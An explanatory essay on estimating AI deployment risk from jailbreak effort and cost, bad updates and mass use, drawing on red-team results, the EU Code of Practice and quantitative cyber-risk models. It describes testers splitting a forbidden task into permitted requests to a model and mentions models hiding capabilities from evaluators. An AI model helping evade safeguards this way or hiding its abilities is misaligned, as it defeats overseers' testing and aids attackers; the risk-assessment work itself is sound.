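Attempts take effort, so the effort needed for a first success may describe a model's resistance better than a failure rate does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) uses this measure. The institute's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. For requests about biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes with one model, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours with another model released six months later, for which they had to develop a new attack. They have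 found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested.

The effort needed to break safeguards can vary widely by type of request, even for one model. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the institute's team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. He attributes progress in safeguards mainly to companies' investment in them, and finds little sign that models become harder to break simply by becoming more capable. He also calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric" and expects attackers' methods to keep improving as well.

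Adversarial users can also spend money instead of time to find a jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of using FAR.AI's automated tools to find one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every field tested. Finding a jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The tools found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

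These costs apply to attackers with little expertise who use these particular tools. For some of the models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also points out that an attacker who fails with one model can try another. If all four models were equally useful to the attacker, the relevant cost would be $58, however well the other three resisted attack. In practice, a more capable model may be worth more effort.

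Time to first success has other weaknesses as a measure of risk. If each attacker succeeds at a constant rate, the first success among many attackers comes much sooner than a single attacker's average suggests. If one person would take 1,000 hours on average to find a jailbreak, the first of 500 people working separately would find one in about two hours on average. The time needed also falls sharply once someone publishes a method. Some of the methods behind the attacks on FAR.AI's weaker models came from public forums and code repositories, and FAR.AI says a person could find them there in about 15 minutes. A developer therefore needs to know both how long a jailbreak takes to find and how long it keeps working after someone finds it.

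The expected number of successful attacks depends on how much effort an attack takes to succeed, how many people want to attack the model, and how much time and money each will spend. Testing the model can't reveal the last two, even if it measures the effort perfectly.

### Testing against a defined attacker

Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty with sabotage, and probabilistic risk assessments generally leave it out. Operating records can help an analyst estimate how often a valve sticks by accident, but not how often someone will jam it on purpose. A saboteur can also choose which components to attack. Two generators may each fail by accident once in 100 demands, but someone who wants to cut a plant's emergency power will try to disable both. An analyst can't estimate the chance of that from the accidental failure rates, even after allowing for common causes.

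The NRC instead requires plants to protect themselves against a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. The description, which is partly secret, includes their training, their weapons and possible help from an insider. At least once every three years, a mock attack force tests each US plant's defences. A good result shows that the plant could stop that kind of attacker, but not how likely an attack is.

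To test Fable 5.1's safeguards, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to try to get the model to write attacks on known software vulnerabilities. The testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. They found no universal jailbreak and could not produce a complete working attack with Fable 5.1 alone. If successes came at a constant hourly rate, the rule of three would put the average time to success at 25 hours or more, with 95% confidence. But attackers learn as they go, and a different team might have been faster, so the result is better read as evidence about testers of this skill with this much time. It makes little sense to apply the rule to the 6,500 requests, because the testers chose each one based on earlier answers.

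In four sessions, the testers obtained a working attack with the help of a second, less capable model. They divided the work into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, none of which gave Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1. The count of forbidden answers in such a session could be zero, even though the testers obtained a working attack.

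## Estimating the risk of a whole deployment

To estimate the risk of a whole service, a developer can add up the failures from ordinary use, a bad update and attacks. The following example uses invented numbers and counts messages.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot answers a billion messages a day, and the developer's best estimate is that one answer in 10 million is harmful in some defined way. At that rate, ordinary use produces 100 failures a day, or 36,500 a year. But if the only evidence is a test of a million messages with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three in a million, or 3,000 failures a day. A model with the estimated rate would pass that test 90% of the time, but one that failed ten times as often would still pass 37% of the time.

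Now suppose the developer updates the model 20 times a year, and one update in 200 has a fault that raises the failure rate a thousandfold, to one in 10,000, until the developer withdraws the update three days later. A faulty update occurs once in ten years on average and causes 300,000 failures. That adds an average of 30,000 failures a year, nearly as many as ordinary use causes. No single year comes close to the average total, though, because about nine years in ten have no faulty update and roughly 36,500 failures, while the rest have at least nine times as many.

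Finally, suppose that 1,000 people a year each make 500 attempts to obtain a forbidden answer, and that each attempt has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success. About 394 of them succeed at least once. A random sample of a million messages from the year's traffic would contain only one or two of their 500,000 attempts, so the clean test provides almost no evidence about attacks.

| Source of failures | Average per year | When they happen |
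|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 36,500 | About 100 every day |
| Bad updates | 30,000 | 300,000 in three days, once in ten years |
| Attackers | 394 | Whenever an attacker first succeeds |

### Which inputs matter most

The average total is about 67,000 failures a year. The developer knows how many messages and updates there are, and has some evidence about the ordinary failure rate. The share of updates that are bad and the number of attackers are guesses. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were:

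| Input | Value in the example | Alternative | New total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure rate | 1 in 10 million | 3 in 1 million | 1.1 million |
| Share of updates that are bad | 1 in 200 | 3 in 100 | 217,000 |
| Time to withdraw a bad update | 3 days | 30 days | 337,000 |
| Number of attackers | 1,000 | 10,000 | 70,000 |
| Success per attack attempt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 117,000 |

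All of these alternatives are plausible. A developer that has released 100 updates without a bad one can conclude only that the true share of bad updates is probably below 3 in 100. In the last row's scenario, someone publishes a jailbreak that works one time in ten and attackers keep using it after their first success, so their 500,000 attempts yield 50,000 harmful answers.

The ordinary failure rate matters most here because the clean test is consistent with a rate 30 times the best estimate. A clean test of ten million messages would lower the upper bound to 300 failures a day. It would not narrow the ranges in the other rows, because it would cover only the current version of the model and hardly any attacks.

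### Severity and time to detection

Suppose failures from ordinary use and bad updates cost $20 each on average, while a successful attack costs $10,000. Each year, failures from ordinary use then cost $730,000, those from bad updates cost $600,000, and successful attacks cost $3.9 million. The attacks make up 0.6% of the failures but 75% of the cost.

Rare disasters could change the result again. If one successful attack in 100,000 caused a billion-dollar loss, the average cost would rise by another $3.9 million a year. Such a loss would happen about once in 250 years, so the developer could not use its own records to confirm or refute the one-in-100,000 rate.

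In this example, withdrawing bad updates after one day instead of three would prevent 20,000 failures a year on average, while halving the ordinary failure rate would prevent 18,250. Detecting a failure early can also reduce the harm it does. A wrong tax calculation does little damage if the user notices it before filing.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the section of the code on the most advanced models, requires developers who sign it to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. Four risks always count as systemic: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Many everyday failures, such as a wrong tax calculation, would probably fall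 outside the chapter's scope.

The chapter's list of risk sources includes the number of business users and end users, and the potential number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. Safeguards must withstand jailbreaking, and testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it.

Its treatment of dependence is less complete. Developers must consider whether a risk could materialise quickly, set off other risks or arise from interactions between AI systems, but no separate entry covers copies of one model failing together. If a planned change gives a developer reason to doubt its earlier safety justification, the developer must reassess the risks before releasing it. An update that looked good in testing, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did, might not trigger this requirement.

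AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the Code's risk modelling and estimation a major advance over current practice and describes the estimates as quantified. But the Code also accepts a qualitative score such as "moderate". For the four specified risks, developers use tiers based on a model's capabilities to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and they may add risk estimates. A model with a thousand users and one with a billion could therefore fall in the same tier.

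Developers must also leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties such as how accurate similar past assessments were. That accuracy is hard to judge if those assessments used only a word such as "moderate" to describe the risk.

### Adapting nuclear methods

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) borrow from the nuclear industry's method. Assessors trace paths from something a model can do, knows or has access to, through intermediate steps, to a harm in society. They then assign each path a likelihood and a severity, using bands that span orders of magnitude. They do not calculate a model's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, as an engineer can with a power grid's generators and transformers, because nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and further training can change how it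 behaves.

The framework calls the three mechanisms in the worked example "accrual", where small harms add up under mass use; "correlation", where a fault spreads as many organisations adopt similar models; and "adversarial exploitation", which covers attacks. Validated models of society are scarce, so assessors will usually have to judge the size of these effects from whatever evidence they have.

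With tenfold bands, ordinary use and bad updates in the worked example would both fall between 10,000 and 100,000 failures a year, and attacks would fall two bands lower. Using the upper bound from the clean test would move ordinary use up two bands. Bands this wide suit such rough inputs, but they can hide progress, since a developer that halved its ordinary failures would stay in the same band.

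### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

A closer match to the attack part of the example comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They estimate the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They first estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, then estimate how it would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts, made them for the other eight kinds of attack. In seven of the nine cases, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty.

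The model and the human experts both gave estimates for ransomware, and the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times the model's. A model can therefore agree well with experts on each probability and still reach a very different total, though this comparison doesn't show which of them was right.

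These calculations assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's abilities, because determined people can usually get round the safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a fifth factor for the chance that an attacker gains this access. A developer's published jailbreak results would help estimate that factor, but not the other four.

Multiplying the averages of these factors gives the wrong answer if they rise and fall together. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that more people may attack when success is more likely, and that their method does not yet measure this link. Suppose a jailbreak is public in half of all years, and in those years 1,900 people attack the invented chatbot, with a 0.19% chance of success per attempt. In the other years, 100 people attack it, with a 0.01% chance per attempt. The yearly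 averages are still 1,000 attackers and a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, but an average of about 585 attackers a year now succeed, instead of 394.

Flawed tests can also make several estimates wrong at once. If testers fail to draw out what a model can do, or the model hides it, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of this to matter more than any other input once analysts include it. In the worked example, a grader that missed nine failures in ten could make the measured failure rates for both ordinary use and attacks ten times too low, and might also delay the discovery of a bad update.

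### False precision

Several of the inputs to the total of 66,894 failures a year are guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Because the total looks like a measurement, people may quote it and forget that it depends on those guesses.

The cyberattack estimates show how a technical detail can change a result. In two of the nine cases, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. Claude did expect AI tools to hinder attackers slightly. But part of the reduction arose because it often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. For quantities such as damage, the method calculates the mean as

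(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

If the most likely value is 10 and the range is 1 to 100, the mean is 23.5. If the most likely value is still 10 but the range is 5 to 20, the mean is 10.8. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they consider more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities.

The usual reply is that verbal estimates depend on the same guesses but make them harder to see. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that sabotage by Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not completely negligible". Reviewers at Anthropic and at METR agreed with this level but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic later described the risk for Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". A reader can't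 tell from these two phrases whether the risk had risen by a tenth or tenfold. The assessment also leaves out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes, so these words don't describe the whole risk of using the model.

Numerical estimates are also easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and none occurs, they have to re-examine their model, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is consistent with almost any outcome. To see whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. They tested only one reviewer, but he would have had less to object to if every estimate had been the word "likely".

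Real outcomes would be a better test, but they are hard to interpret. Attackers' methods and AI systems both change quickly, so an analyst who sees more ransomware can't easily tell how much of the increase is due to AI.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept some loss of precision to cover more kinds of risk, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. A precise failure rate for ordinary messages could answer the wrong question if most of the harm comes from attacks.

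Rough numbers can be good enough for choosing between two measures. In the worked example, withdrawing bad updates after one day instead of three prevents more failures than halving the ordinary rate if more than about one update in 220 is bad. The developer only needs to know whether the share of bad updates is above or below that level, though the example's guess of one in 200 is too close to it to show which measure is better. Rough numbers are much less useful for showing that a service meets a limit. If a regulator allowed 100,000 failures a year, the service would comply under the estimate of 67,000 but not under four of the five alternatives in the earlier table.

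### What to publish with a failure rate

A reader needs eight pieces of information to use a published failure rate in an estimate like this one. The right-hand column shows what the developer of the invented chatbot might publish:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | One user message and the model's reply |
| Input mix | Consumer chats from one month, without business accounts or agent runs |
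| Sample size and bound | No failures in 1 million messages, so probably fewer than 3 in a million |
| Exposure | 1 billion messages a day |
| Worst input class | Messages in one rarely used language: 1 in 10,000 of all messages, with 1 failure in 2,000 |
| Success by number of attempts | 0.1% after one attempt, 39% after 500 |
| Shared causes | 20 updates a year, each sent to all users at once, and three days to withdraw a bad one |
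| Severity | $20 for an ordinary failure, $10,000 for a successful attack |

The rare language in the table accounts for half of the 100 ordinary failures expected each day, so fixing the model's weakness in that language would halve the rate of ordinary failures.

Developers already have much of this information, and the EU Code covers some of it. The Code suggests using large enough samples and documenting how test conditions differ from real use. It also requires at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These can show readers what kind of questions the testers asked, but five examples are too few to confirm a failure rate of one in a million.

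Publishing the full report could help attackers by revealing which language the model handles worst. The Code instead gives the EU's AI Office access to the full report, generally without redactions. The developer publishes a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove details that would weaken its safeguards. For the invented chatbot, the summary could give the failure rate for the worst class of inputs without naming the language.
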